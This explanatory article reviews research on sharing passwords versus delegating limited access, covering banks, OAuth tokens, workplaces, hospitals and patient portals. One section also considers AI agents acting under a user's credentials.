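# Credential sharing with AI agents: what research on delegated access shows

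## What is the difference between sharing a password and delegating access?

Credential sharing means letting another person or program use one's own password, one-time code or other proof of identity for an online service. The service then cannot tell the two users apart. Delegation means giving someone limited authority that the service treats as separate from the account owner's. People have long shared passwords with colleagues, relatives and carers. Many now share them with AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use software to pursue a user's goal, for example by sending mail or buying goods. Sharing a password and delegating access can produce the same result, but they differ in the information the service has at the time and in what anyone can do about it afterwards.

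### One bill, paid two ways

Suppose Ruth is in hospital and wants her neighbour Daniel to pay one electricity bill from her bank account. In the first version, she reads him her username and password over the phone. Daniel types them into the bank's website, and the bank authenticates him, which means it checks that he controls a credential tied to the account. According to the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards agency, this check is meant to demonstrate that the person logging in is the person associated with the account. Daniel passes the check even though he is not that person.

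The bank now opens a session, a continuing exchange with the user that begins at login. So that the user doesn't have to type the password on every page, the bank gives the browser a secret string, usually in a session cookie, and the browser sends it with each request. When Daniel clicks "pay", the bank makes a separate decision, called authorization, about whether this user may make the payment. It checks what Ruth may do with her own account, which is nearly everything.

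With Ruth's bank password, Daniel can pay the bill, but he can also read her statements, add himself as a payee, or change the password and lock her out. The bank may notice an unfamiliar computer, but that could also be Ruth using a new laptop. Its records will show that Ruth made the payment. When she comes home, the only way she can remove Daniel's access is to change the password, which also shuts out every other person or program that relied on the old one.

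In the second version, Ruth uses a feature that the bank has built for helpers, such as *Shared Access* at WESTconsin, an American credit union. Ruth would enter Daniel's name, phone number and email address and choose the accounts he may use. Daniel would receive his own username and a temporary password, take a verification call, and choose a new password. He could then schedule one-time bill payments up to a dollar limit that Ruth sets, but he could not add or edit payees or set up automatic payments. The credit union now authenticates him as Daniel and authorizes his actions based on what Ruth has allowed. Because he has his own login, the credit union can record the payment under his name and can deny him access without affecting Ruth's.

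Delegated access can still be broader than the task requires. At WESTconsin, a delegate with permission to pay bills can also see balances, account history and all payees, and move money between the owner's accounts. Daniel needs none of that to pay one electricity bill. Under the stricter ideal, which security engineers call least privilege, a delegate gets only the access the task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

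When the helper is a program, the service usually issues it an access token, a string that represents a stated permission and usually expires. The token's scope is the list of things it permits. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the next version of the main standard for such tokens, gives the example of an app that manages a person's finances. The customer logs in at the bank and approves the app's request there, and the bank issues the app a token for the transaction history. The app never holds the password. Hardt and colleagues point out that an app with the password would have to store it, typically in readable form, and would gain broad access that the customer could not narrow or time-limit. A thief who broke into the app would also get the password, and with it access to any other site where the customer had reused it.

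### A framework for comparing ways to delegate

In *Explicit Delegation using Configurable Cookies*, Llewellyn-Jones, Jenkinson and Stajano (2016) describe a framework for delegation that grew out of their work at the University of Cambridge on Pico, a device to replace passwords. A replacement has to support whatever people already do with passwords, including giving others access. The framework has three parties: a delegator (Ruth), a delegate (Daniel) and a service (the bank). The delegator permits the delegate to use the service within certain constraints. The framework covers only permissions, not whether Daniel has a duty to pay a bill or what happens if he forgets.

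On this account, people delegate for five purposes. In value-sharing, several people enjoy the same service at once, as when flatmates stream from one Netflix account. Effort-sharing spreads work, as when a communications team runs a single company account on social media. In effort-transfer, one helper takes over a task and ideally has access only while doing it. A repair shop may need the administrator password to check a laptop but does not need to see the photos on it. Ruth's electricity bill is another example. Value-transfer gives the recipient something they can use up, such as the credit card and PIN that parents give a child to take to the shop. Self-delegation instead reduces a person's own access. A traveller might carry logins for only a few essential or low-value accounts, so that a theft abroad exposes little. A shared password can serve all of these purposes except self-delegation,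 because it always gives full access to the account.

Llewellyn-Jones and colleagues compare methods by rating each on a set of properties. Usability is how easily people manage the method. Flexibility, which they also call expressiveness, is how precisely the owner can state what the delegate may do: read but not write, say, or use the account for one afternoon only. The less secure a method is, the more the owner must trust the delegate not to do what the technology fails to prevent. Accountability concerns who can prove what the delegate did, whether the owner, the service, both together or nobody. Deniability is the inverse, and concerns the parties to whom the delegate can plausibly deny an action. Revocability concerns who, if anyone, can withdraw the delegate's access without removing the owner's. They also note who has to take part at each stage. If the owner must be present at every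 use, she can approve or refuse each action as it happens.

Their own alternative to sharing a password is sharing a session cookie. Ruth's phone, running the Pico app, logs in to the website and receives a cookie. Daniel scans a code on her screen to transfer the cookie to his phone. When his phone later places the cookie in his browser, the site opens as though Ruth had logged in, and he never learns her password.

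How much control this gives depends on what the cookie contains. Llewellyn-Jones and colleagues use the publishing software WordPress as their example. Its cookie holds a username, an expiry time, a random string for that session, and a hash, a checksum that the site computes from the other fields and a fragment of its stored password data. If Daniel alters the expiry time, the checksum no longer matches and the site rejects the cookie. The site can also end the session early by removing the random string from Ruth's database entry.

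In simplified form, their comparison comes out as follows.

| Property | Shared password | Shared session cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | High | Medium |
| Flexibility | Minimal | Medium |
| Security | Minimal | Medium |
| Trust required in the delegate | Maximal | Medium |
| Who can prove what the delegate did | Nobody | Owner and service together |
| To whom the delegate can deny it | Everyone | Owner alone, or service alone |
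| Who can cut off only the delegate | Nobody | The service |

The ratings are based on analysis and a working prototype, not a user trial, and Llewellyn-Jones (2017), in *Explicit Delegation Using Configurable Cookies (Transcript of Discussion)*, called the work "very preliminary research". The "medium" rating for flexibility looks generous, because WordPress only lets the owner choose between a cookie that lasts two days and one that lasts two weeks, and sets no further limit on what the holder may do in that time.

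### Why revocation implies accountability

According to the paper, two rows of the table are linked because a service that can revoke a delegate's access separately can also hold the delegate to account. Suppose the bank wants to shut out Daniel and keep serving Ruth. To refuse his next request and accept hers, it must be able to detect some difference between them, such as a separate username, token or cookie. The bank can log that same detail with each action, which gives it a record of which actions were Daniel's.

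When Ruth shares her bank password with Daniel, their requests carry the same credential, so the bank cannot tell them apart. It cannot attribute a payment to Daniel or revoke his access without also revoking hers. Even an owner who does not care about logs and only wants an easy way to remove a helper needs a service that can distinguish between the two of them.

The claim concerns ability, and a service may well be able to distinguish two callers without recording which did what. Under the cookie scheme, WordPress can also distinguish one session from another but cannot identify which is Daniel's and which is Ruth's own. Ruth's phone can, because every cookie passes through it. If the site logged activity by session and Ruth supplied her list, the two records together could show what Daniel did. Llewellyn-Jones and colleagues nonetheless credit the site alone with the power to revoke. This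 fits poorly with their own claim, because the site can end any session but cannot identify the right one without Ruth's help.

The record also can't show who is using a credential. Daniel can pass the cookie to his sister as easily as Ruth passed it to him, and the record would still attribute his sister's actions to him. Llewellyn-Jones and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

### Why limits depend on the service, and why passwords persist

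Ruth would be safest if Daniel could make one payment to the electricity company and do nothing else. She cannot arrange that herself, because paying, adding a payee and changing the password all happen on the bank's computers, and only the bank can allow one and refuse another. Llewellyn-Jones and colleagues conclude that an owner can reduce her exposure in this way only if the service lets her specify fine-grained permissions. The "configurable cookies" in their title would contain limits that the owner writes and the site enforces. Access tokens also depend on the service. Hardt and colleagues explain that an app can ask for read-only access if the service has defined a read-only scope, and the server that holds the data must then enforce it.

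In practice, the service decides what an owner can delegate. Under U.S. Bank's *What can a Shared Access user see and do?*, a business owner or wealth-management customer can let a helper pay billers already on the owner's list, and can remove the helper at any time. A customer with an ordinary personal account can only let a helper view it. If Ruth banks there as a personal customer, she cannot use Shared Access to let a helper pay her electricity bill, but she can do so by sharing her password.

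A service can also offer delegation but restrict it so tightly that people work around it. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) describes someone who has permission to query and update a database and wants a program of doubtful quality to run a single query. If the rules forbid passing permissions on, that person cannot give the program permission only to query. They may be tempted to share their full credential instead, which would also lose the record of who did what. Karp recommends asking people to follow a policy on onward delegation and logging exceptions, rather than blocking it outright. This advice comes from consulting experience, without measurements to support it, but it matches the logic of the 2016 framework.

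Limits on a delegate don't always need the service's support. Matetic, Schneider and colleagues (2018) built *DelegaTEE*, an intermediary that holds the owner's password, applies her limits and keeps the log without the service's help. The owner then has to trust the intermediary and its hardware instead of the delegate.

Shared passwords score highest on usability because of their faults. They need no cooperation from the service and no account for the helper, and they work in much the same way on almost every website. Because a shared password carries no restrictions, Ruth has nothing to configure. Her phone call to Daniel takes a minute, while the credit union's procedure involves a form, two emails, a verification call and a new password to remember. Finer control would take more work, since a more expressive language for permissions is harder to use. Llewellyn-Jones and colleagues cite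 a study of a smartphone-based access system in which Bauer and colleagues found that people tended to pick the delegation option they understood best, even when they knew it was not the one they wanted. People also share passwords as a sign of trust, and a list of restrictions may look like suspicion.

### An AI agent in the delegate's place

The framework doesn't require the delegate to be human. Pico's designers noticed that its ordinary login was already a delegation to software, because the owner's phone logs in and then hands the cookie to her browser. If an AI agent pays the electricity bill instead of Daniel, Ruth has the same choice between giving it her password and giving it its own permission.

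In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) borrow from contract law and treat the user as delegator and the agent as delegate. They require that agents have an identity distinct from the user's and act only under a user's delegation. They classify delegation without constraints as impersonation, in which the agent acts as the owner with all of the owner's authority. Their narrower forms of delegation restrict the actions or resources, attach conditions such as a location, or expire at a set time. An agent with Ruth's bank password has unconstrained delegation, regardless of what she told it to do.

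Login and revocation both change when the delegate is software. NIST defines a login as a session between a person and a system, so an agent that signs in with Ruth's password passes a check meant for people. An agent may also have further steps queued when the owner withdraws permission. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency in the age of AI agents, therefore says revocation should halt pending automated actions and invalidate active credentials while keeping the owner's account active.

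The assumption most likely to fail is that personal trust can replace technical limits when a password is shared. Ruth trusts Daniel partly because he is a person. She can ask him what he did, he has a reputation in the street, and a court could hold him liable. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that human delegates are responsible by default, because others can question and sanction them and because they have legal duties. When an agent approves something, no one is responsible unless somebody has designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility. Dykstra is writing about security work inside organisations, but the point also applies to a household account. If an agent with Ruth's password pays the wrong company, the bank's record shows Ruth's name, and she can't ask a neighbour what happened, as she could with Daniel.

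## Why do people share passwords at work?

Employees share passwords mainly because several of them do one job through one account, while most online services are designed for one user per account. Others share because their employer has not yet given them an account, or has given them one too limited for their job. Late and limited accounts are a particular problem in hospitals, where a doctor may need a patient's record within minutes.

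### Sharing within a team

*Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of American workers, both done in 2018. In the first, 98 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered open-ended questions. The researchers used the answers to write the second survey, which was mostly multiple-choice and was completed by 288 people on Mechanical Turk and a similar site. These respondents marked which of 498 common accounts they shared with colleagues and described up to three of them in detail, for a total of 814 descriptions.

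The 288 respondents shared an average of 11.4 accounts each at work. Facebook was the most common (36% of respondents), followed by company email (34%), Google Drive (30%) and the delivery company UPS (27%). Much of this sharing probably happens inside small teams, since the group sharing the account had five people or fewer in just over half of the 814 cases. Respondents used 62% of the accounts at least once a week.

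The average of 11 doesn't measure how common sharing is, because Song and colleagues screened out anyone who shared no account at work. They cite other surveys for how common it is. In a 2019 SurveyMonkey poll of 1,507 US adults, 34% reported sharing passwords or accounts with co-workers. In a survey of 1,167 people by Stanton and colleagues, 23% sometimes shared passwords within their work group. Song and colleagues call sharing a "norm", which fits the people they surveyed better than the whole workforce.

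Respondents gave colleagues access in four ways:

- **Direct sharing:** they told colleagues the password aloud or sent it by email or text message.
- **A common location:** they left it on a whiteboard or in a spreadsheet.
- **A shared system:** they used a password manager, or a formula from which everyone could work out the current password from the date.
- **Access without the password:** one person kept the password and logged the others in, or sent them a link to reset it.

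People mostly used low-tech methods to share a password after it changed. They passed on the new one aloud for 34% of the accounts, wrote it on paper or a board for 19%, and emailed it for 17%. They used a password manager for only 6%. Many took their own precautions. One manufacturing firm kept its passwords on a board beside the computers, took them down whenever it hired a stranger, and put them back once the new employee had passed probation.

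The researchers also asked why respondents shared each account, and a respondent could give several reasons.

| Reason for sharing | Share of the 814 accounts |
|---|---|
| A central place for work and information | 49% |
| Managing the company's official accounts together | 40% |
| Seeing each other's activities, work and transactions | 36% |
| Fewer logins and passwords | 33% |
| Temporary or emergency access | 24% |
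| Saving money | 18% |
| Trust and connection | 8% |

The three most common reasons all concern joint work. A respondent in hospitality said that a single Facebook account gives the brand one image, while several would confuse customers. The least common reasons were saving money and showing trust, which earlier studies found to be leading motives among couples and households. Temporary access, the closest match to Ruth asking Daniel to pay one bill, was a reason for only a quarter of the accounts. In the Cambridge framework's terms, office workers share passwords more for effort-sharing than for effort-transfer.

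Some respondents shared a whole account even though the service let them share less. Google Drive, for example, lets people with separate accounts work on the same file. Song and colleagues told respondents not to count this as account sharing, but many still reported sharing the full Google Drive login. Several explained that sharing the login saved them from forwarding links and changing permissions.

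### What goes wrong in a shared account

Song and colleagues quote respondents on the problems of sharing passwords but do not report how many had each problem. The most basic one is that people can't tell who did what. A retail worker described finding wrong information in a financial account and not knowing who had entered it. Two government employees who ran one Facebook account sometimes fixed the same customer's problem twice, because neither could see whether the other had dealt with it.

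People who share an account also interfere with each other's work. Some services log out the first user when a second logs in. At one company, two people adjusting the same Google advertising account cancelled each other's changes and locked the account.

Changing a shared password can shut out people who still need it. At a technology company, a manager changed the logins but forgot to update the shared spreadsheet, and nobody could contact customers until the manager came in the next day. Elsewhere, colleagues who hadn't heard about a change kept trying the old password until the service locked everyone out. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone, also causes delays because the code usually goes to one person. An employee of one bank customer couldn't log in until a colleague was free to enter the code.

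Keeping the same password after someone leaves the company can also cause problems. One employee who left on bad terms changed several passwords and the recovery email address, and the company took some time to get its accounts back. In the second survey, 42% of responses about departing colleagues mentioned changing the password, and 19% reported doing nothing. Some of those who did nothing wanted the former colleague to keep using the account. Others trusted the person or thought the account was unimportant, and one said the company would bear any loss.

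### Which credentials people guard

People do not share all their work accounts. For *'It's Problematic but I'm not Concerned'* (2022), Wang, Faklaris and colleagues interviewed 23 employees of a US university in 2020, eight of them IT workers. Seventeen shared accounts in some way, but none reported sharing the university email account in their own name.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the university's training may explain this, and Faklaris (2021) suggests the same in *Account sharing sheds light on social cybersecurity*. Other results in the study make that explanation doubtful. Only two of the 15 people outside IT could recall any policy on accounts or devices, and several shared other passwords freely. One student's group kept its passwords in a chat that many people could read.

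One explanation is that people are more careful with credentials that expose something of their own. A marketing manager admitted being "a little flippant" about some work accounts and more careful with personal ones, which held financial information. Two decades earlier, Adams and Sasse (1999) found a similar pattern in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, which drew on 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews at two companies. Employees regarded email and personnel files as sensitive, but often saw customer databases and financial data as less so. Staff at a construction company emphatically rejected its policy of issuing group passwords even for individual email, while staff at a technology company that issued individual passwords for group work wanted shared ones.

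This explanation also fits the high figure for company email in the 2019 survey. Teams often used a company email account as a common address for customers and orders, so sharing it didn't expose anyone's private correspondence. People seem to protect accounts that are personally connected to them, whatever the type of account.

Some people give up even that protection when they want help with an inbox. An IT worker told Wang and colleagues about an employee who gave an assistant an email password so the assistant could schedule appointments and fend off vendors. When a new PIN for online banking later arrived in the inbox, the assistant used it with the bank account number to take small sums and then large ones. Another IT worker said that people often volunteered their university credentials out of trust. The finding that nobody shared a personal university login therefore applies only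 to the 23 interviewees, who included just one professor and no assistants to faculty.

The theft also shows how people can misjudge risk. They tend to consider only what an account contains, but an inbox also receives PINs and password-reset links for other accounts. The interviewees outside IT mostly considered their shared accounts low-risk because they held no financial or confidential data. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker may want such an account as a way into the university's network, or may try its password on other sites.

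### Hospitals

Hospital staff share passwords even though regulations in many countries, including Israel and the United States, require each member of medical staff to have a unique login and keep the password secret. These rules are meant to let hospitals check who has opened or changed a patient's record.

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed Hebrew-speaking medical staff online in 2014 for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017). Of the 299 who answered, 220 (74%) had received a colleague's password at least once. The researchers asked about receiving a password because they feared that asking about giving one away would suggest guilt. They did not ask whether recipients used the password, though the reasons people gave suggest that many did. All 45 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, had received a colleague's password, compared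 with 38 of the 66 nurses.

Two of the reasons concern how the hospital set up access. Some staff had to use the system but had no account, and others had an account without the permissions they needed for their work. The table compares how often each group gave these reasons with how often all other respondents did.

| Group | Had no account | Lacked the necessary permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% (others 28%) | 56% (others 25%) |
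| Interns | 83% (others 33%) | 69% (others 24%) |
| Nurses | 10% (others 61%) | 15% (others 45%) |

Hassidim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hospitals organise work. Israeli medical students may change department every week, but registering for an account is slow. On understaffed night shifts, senior doctors pass administrative tasks to students and interns whose accounts do not allow them. Nurses have a defined list of duties, so a hospital can match their permissions to it more exactly. They can also refer anything else to a doctor, while a doctor in charge may have nobody to refer it to. This account is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The comparisons also cover about 280 people, but only 220 had received a login, so the gap for nurses may be partly because few of them had received one at all.

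The 74% figure is not a reliable estimate for hospital staff in general. The researchers recruited through colleagues and Facebook groups, and only about 300 of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the invitation responded. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. A senior doctor could also have been recalling something that happened years earlier, when they were an intern.

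For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed or observed hundreds of medical workers and shadowed clinicians. They found passwords on sticky notes in medication rooms, and whole hospital units that shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the machine. Staff often taught newcomers such workarounds as the correct practice. They give no counts, so the study is better evidence of what happens in hospitals than of how often it happens.

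It also shows how much time logging in can take. One doctor used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes and took a minute to log back in. The doctor estimated that this added up to almost an hour and a half over a 14-hour day. An interviewee in *Qualitative study exploring the phenomenon of multiple electronic prescribing systems* (2018) had about seven hospital passwords to remember. Clinicians respond by keeping sessions open, and some stay logged in for the next person as a "professional courtesy", which has the same effect as sharing the password until the session ends.

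Permissions also don't keep up with changes in people's jobs. Koppel and colleagues note that residents change service every 30 days, so a hospital that limits their access to one service has to reset it each time. After a reset, a resident may be asked about a former patient whose record they can no longer open.

Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, found less open sharing in one department of a Dutch hospital, two years after it adopted a new records system. They held 17 interviews and observed six staff at work. Five members of the support team said that colleagues shared logins, but most interviewees denied doing so, and the researchers never saw it happen. Boonstra and colleagues suspect that doctors were reluctant to admit breaking confidentiality rules. Sharing may also have been rarer there than in the hospitals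 that Koppel and colleagues visited. The interviewees who discussed sharing blamed a lack of time or of a computer within reach. One doctor imagined a busy colleague taking a call about a patient's medicine and telling the caller to just fix it.

### The risks to patients

The Dutch support staff worried most about what could happen when someone acts under a doctor's name. Someone who lacks the doctor's knowledge might order the wrong medicine, and a patient with an allergy could die. A doctor in the same study added that once you share your login, you cannot know whether the other person will use it again. Staff foresaw these risks, but the study records no case of a patient harmed by a shared login.

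Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital technician who used a doctor's PIN to create fake patient reports. They also cite their earlier research on doctors who ordered medicines for the wrong patient because a colleague had left a different patient's record open on the computer. That mistake comes from the same habit of continuing in someone else's session, though it doesn't require sharing a password.

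Refusing to share can also put a patient at risk if the only staff member on the ward has no access to the record. In the Dutch hospital, some doctors gave nurses spoken permission to dispense a medicine and entered the order later, so the nurse could act at once without borrowing the doctor's login. If the doctor forgot to enter the order, however, the system would show that the patient had never received the medicine.

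### When permission arrives too late

Access can be slow outside hospitals too. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How users bypass access control*, studied the experiences of 118 people in a multinational company. Most of the problems came from the procedure for changing permissions, which could take a long time, and from inexperienced people deciding who should have access. Employees got around the controls, for example by sharing passwords. Such a company has an official way to delegate access, but the permission may not arrive before the task is due.

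Some software has no official way to give several people access without a shared password. *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information in Clinical Trials?* (2011) describes research teams that used passwords to protect files containing patients' details. The file formats allowed only one password per document, so everyone who needed a document had to know its password. Teams often used the same password for many files, and commonly had no formal process for changing it after somebody left. The university staff had the same problem with Instagram, where each page had one password and several people had to post to it.

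### Misconduct or poor design?

Most researchers who have studied password sharing attribute it to a mismatch between single-user accounts and shared work, while employers and regulators usually treat it as a breach of the rules. The two groups disagree more about the cause, and therefore about what an employer should do, than about the dangers.

The case for forbidding all sharing depends on accountability. According to the US federal standards that Adams and Sasse cite, individual passwords make each person answerable, discourage misuse, allow a record of who used the system, and spare a group from changing its password whenever a member leaves. Later studies describe cases where each of these protections failed, including the untraceable entries in a retailer's accounts, the assistant who stole through a borrowed inbox, and the former employee who took over company logins. Adams and Sasse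 also interviewed a man who used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would take the blame if anything went wrong.

Hospitals also need individual logins to catch staff who read records without permission. Boonstra and colleagues cite the Haga Hospital, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €460,000 in 2019 after more than 80 employees bypassed the limits on access to a well-known patient's file.

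A shared password can also spread beyond the people its owner trusted. At the university that Wang and colleagues studied, about 20 students had given their logins to their parents, who passed them to a financial aid advising company, giving it access to the students' records. An IT worker found out when the accounts all showed logins from the same internet address.

The best evidence suggests that password sharing is most common where the official arrangement leaves people without a workable account. Hassidim and colleagues found that interns, who most often lacked an account, used colleagues' logins for that reason far more than nurses did. In the office survey, the main reasons for sharing were legitimate parts of the job, and two-factor authentication and password resets failed because they were designed for a single user. Song and colleagues add that even NIST's 2017 digital identity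 guidelines did not cover password sharing.

Researchers also argue that strict rules can damage the accountability they are meant to protect. Hassidim and colleagues warn that tougher checks can backfire, because staff can leave a smart card for a colleague as easily as a password, and fingerprint readers might drive them back to paper. Adams and Sasse write that once employees decide one security measure is pointless, they may start to ignore the others.

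Design explains less of the sharing that people choose for convenience. Respondents shared whole Google Drive accounts when they could have shared single files, and the university's students had an official way to let parents see their information. Song and colleagues concede that selective sharing won't suit everyone, and Wang and colleagues doubt that new delegation features will help if people don't use them. A fair test of the design explanation would promptly give one group of staff adequate accounts and compare its sharing with another group's. None of these studies did this, and none measured how often sharing leads to harm.

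The evidence so far suggests that a blanket ban makes most sense for accounts that belong to one person, and least sense where a service offers a team only one login. Adams and Sasse proposed a similar division in 1999, with shared passwords for a team's common information and individual passwords for everything else. Under their proposal, a shared password still does not show which team member did what. An IT team at the university partly solved this problem by keeping its shared passwords in an electronic vault. Members had to log in to the vault under their own names to get a password. The vault recorded who took it out, when and why, although the service they then used it for still could not distinguish between them.

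For urgent work, Hassidim and colleagues suggest letting any hospital user take a single action with full permissions, while the system notifies a senior doctor or security officer. A junior doctor could then treat the patient without borrowing a login, and the action would be recorded under that doctor's own name. Bartsch and Sasse recommend quicker, simpler procedures for changing permissions. They also advise companies to give staff guidance on how to break the rules, including the rule against sharing passwords, since some will break them anyway.

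According to a case study in the 2021 REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, work by Sasse and colleagues influenced the National Cyber Security Centre's revised guidance on passwords. That influence concerned the general burden of managing passwords, and whether people should be allowed to share them is still disputed.

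## Why do patients and families share passwords when proxy accounts exist?

Patients share passwords with relatives mainly because a password works immediately. A proxy account is a separate login that lets a helper act in someone else's account under the helper's own name. Getting one often requires forms, phone calls and an extra password, and the helper sees the same pages as they would with the patient's password. Many patients have never heard of proxy accounts, and some hospital staff advise sharing the password instead. The best evidence comes from patient portals, the websites where patients read test results, book appointments and write to their doctors. Most US hospitals offer a formal way to give a relative access, so researchers can count how many people use it.

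### How a proxy account works

Suppose Ruth wants Daniel, the neighbour who paid her electricity bill, to follow her hospital treatment too. She names him in the portal or on a paper form. The hospital confirms her permission and his identity, then gives him his own login, as the credit union would. If he has never been a patient there, he may first have to open his own portal account. He can then read Ruth's results and write to her doctor, who sees that the message came from him (Wolff, Dukhanin and colleagues, *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults*, 2022).

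Researchers call such helpers care partners, and many now call the arrangement "shared access". People consulted for *Co-Designing an Initiative to Increase Shared Access to Older Adults' Patient Portals* (2023) found the older term, "proxy access", too easy to confuse with a health care proxy, a person with legal authority to make medical decisions for someone who can't.

Few patients register a helper on their portal account. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* (Salmi, Peereboom and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which fewer than 3% of adult portal accounts had one. Physician's Weekly reported on a study of 49,382 older patients at one academic health system, where only 10.4% of those with dementia had a registered care partner, compared with 3.3% of the rest.

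Helpers use the portals anyway. Salmi and colleagues describe a study by Pecina and colleagues of the 752,551 messages that one health system received through its portal in a year. Senders used the patient's login for 99.3% of the messages and a helper's own login for 0.7%. The researchers then read 3,000 messages and judged that someone other than the patient had written 7.4% of them, based on phrases such as "John needs a refill". They could not tell for another 8.9%. On these figures, helpers wrote about ten times as many messages as they sent from their own logins.

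### What hospitals offer and what their staff advise

Some hospitals don't offer proxy accounts to caregivers of adult patients. Latulipe, Mazumder and colleagues (2020) had researchers pose as the children of older patients and ask 102 US hospitals about portal access. They chose one independent hospital and one from a larger health system in every state and the District of Columbia. According to Physician's Weekly, 69 hospitals (68%) offered these accounts, 26 did not, and staff at seven were unsure. Hospitals in larger systems offered them more often (80%) than independent ones (55%).

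Of the 69 hospitals with proxy accounts, 21 required the patient and the caregiver to come in together and 20 required only the patient to come in. The other 28 let people set up the account from home. A required visit is hardest for patients who are too ill or frail to travel, and these patients often need a helper.

The researchers asked staff at 94 hospitals about sharing the password. Staff at 42 (45%) recommended it, 29 discouraged it and 23 took no position. Staff recommended it at 19 of the 25 hospitals without proxy accounts (76%) and at 23 of the 69 with them (33%), so the lack of proxy accounts explains much of the advice but not all of it. What staff tell a caller may differ from the hospital's written policy, and a sample of two hospitals per state does not represent the country.

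Even people who campaign for proxy accounts struggle to get them. *Shared Access to Adults' Patient Portals* (Wachenheim, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 attempts to give or obtain shared access at 17 health organisations, made by 18 members of a group that promotes it. Fifteen attempts succeeded, of which eight took less than an hour, one took a full day and six took longer. Some organisations required paper forms with both signatures, and some help desks answered only in business hours. One participant had to open an account for a husband who wasn't a patient there, which meant linking his identity to his credit record. Technical support told another participant that an adult patient could not give anyone access, and to use the patient's login instead. Twenty-four attempts are too few for a reliable failure rate, but members of the public would probably do worse than these volunteers.

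The difficulty of setting up a proxy account depends on more than the software. One of Salmi's co-authors, a doctor who specialises in medical computing, tried to register as his mother's proxy. They couldn't do it through the website or the app, her doctor's office didn't know how to help, and a visit to the clinic resulted in a login that never fully worked. His aunt, whose hospital used software from the same company, gave him access online without trouble.

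Most proxy accounts also give the helper access to the whole record. Wolff, Kim and colleagues (2018) examined 20 large health systems in *An environmental scan of shared access to patient portals*. All 20 offered shared access, but only half mentioned it on the portal's registration page, and only two said that patients could choose what a helper may do. A patient who finds the feature may therefore see no gain in privacy over sharing the password.

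Portals can give proxies narrower access. The *Patient Engagement Playbook*, a guide from the US government's health-technology office (ONC), describes a portal at the University of California, San Francisco. The portal shows parents the medication list and social history of a child under 12 but hides both from parents of teenagers. Hiding individual sensitive items throughout an adult's record is harder, and Wachenheim and colleagues don't expect a solution soon.

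### A year of promoting shared access

Three American health organisations tested whether information and help would persuade more people to register for shared access. *Users' perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access* (Dukhanin, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) describes the year-long programme, which ran in three primary care clinics, a geriatric clinic and a cancer clinic for older people. Staff handed out brochures, put up posters and published web pages with the registration steps. In three clinics, medical assistants raised the subject while showing patients to a room. Doctors could add a paragraph about shared access to patients' after-visit summaries, and staff could help patients register someone before they went home. Printing and shipping the first materials cost $313 to $808 per clinic.

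In *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults' Patient Portals*, Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues (2025) measured the results in the records of 16,005 patients aged 65 or over.

| Measure | Six months before | Twelve months during | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who newly registered a care partner | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Monthly logins per registered care partner | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
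| Test results each care partner viewed per month | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Clinicians' notes each care partner viewed per month | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Gleason and colleagues' own figures show no rise in registration, although they write of "modest success" in raising it. The middle column covers twice as long a period as the others, so its 1.3% is about the same pace as before. Care partners who had registered did use the portal more, but the study had no comparison clinics, so this might have happened anyway.

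One reason may be that few patients noticed the programme. Gleason and colleagues surveyed patients and care partners through the portal afterwards, and 1,755 people replied, 15% of those invited. Only 7% remembered the written materials, and 8% remembered talking to staff about shared access. Among the patients who replied, 43% knew that shared access existed, but only a third of those patients had registered anyone. Some of the others may have had no helper. Of the 91 care partners who replied, 48 used the patient's login, 31 used their own and 12 switched between the two.

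Dukhanin and colleagues looked for the reasons in 11 focus groups and 10 interviews with clinic staff, and in survey comments from 392 patients and 79 care partners. Staff found that the programme took little work, and they liked knowing who was writing to them. But some clinicians thought explaining logins was a poor use of a medical visit, and one physician suspected that families would rather "keep flying under the radar" with the patient's password.

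Families' comments mostly support that suspicion. Those who had registered generally found it easy, but many others thought the patient's login was good enough. One care partner liked having "no additional account to keep track of". Another managed a patient's money under a power of attorney and was already used to logging in to other sites as that person. Clinicians probably know the risks, yet the researchers often heard that they don't use shared access when they look after their own relatives.

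These results give little support to the idea that easier registration would end password sharing, but the programme was a weak test of it. The programme changed the information people received about registration more than the process itself. One organisation introduced a paperless form, but only for care partners who were also its patients. Dukhanin and colleagues add that some clinics may have simplified the process before the programme began, in which case the "before" figures already include any benefit. Registration in these clinics was indeed higher than the 3% found elsewhere, at 5.0% of patients in primary care, 19.7% in the cancer clinic and 24.6% in the geriatric clinic. However, cancer and geriatric patients are also more likely to have relatives closely involved in their care, which could account for much of the difference.

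Deciding on shared access when a patient joins the portal might work better, as Dukhanin and colleagues propose. A hospital could, for example, give the patient's emergency contact shared access unless the patient declines. Among people who had recently opened a portal account, 2.6% registered a care partner, compared with 1.2% of established users. This difference is consistent with the proposal, but the first figure represents only 16 patients.

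At the organisation with the most registered care partners, staff who noticed someone else writing from a patient's login warned that they would deactivate the account if it continued. These warnings may have encouraged people to register, though the three organisations differed in many other ways. Under this policy, a patient could lose access to the portal because of what a relative did.

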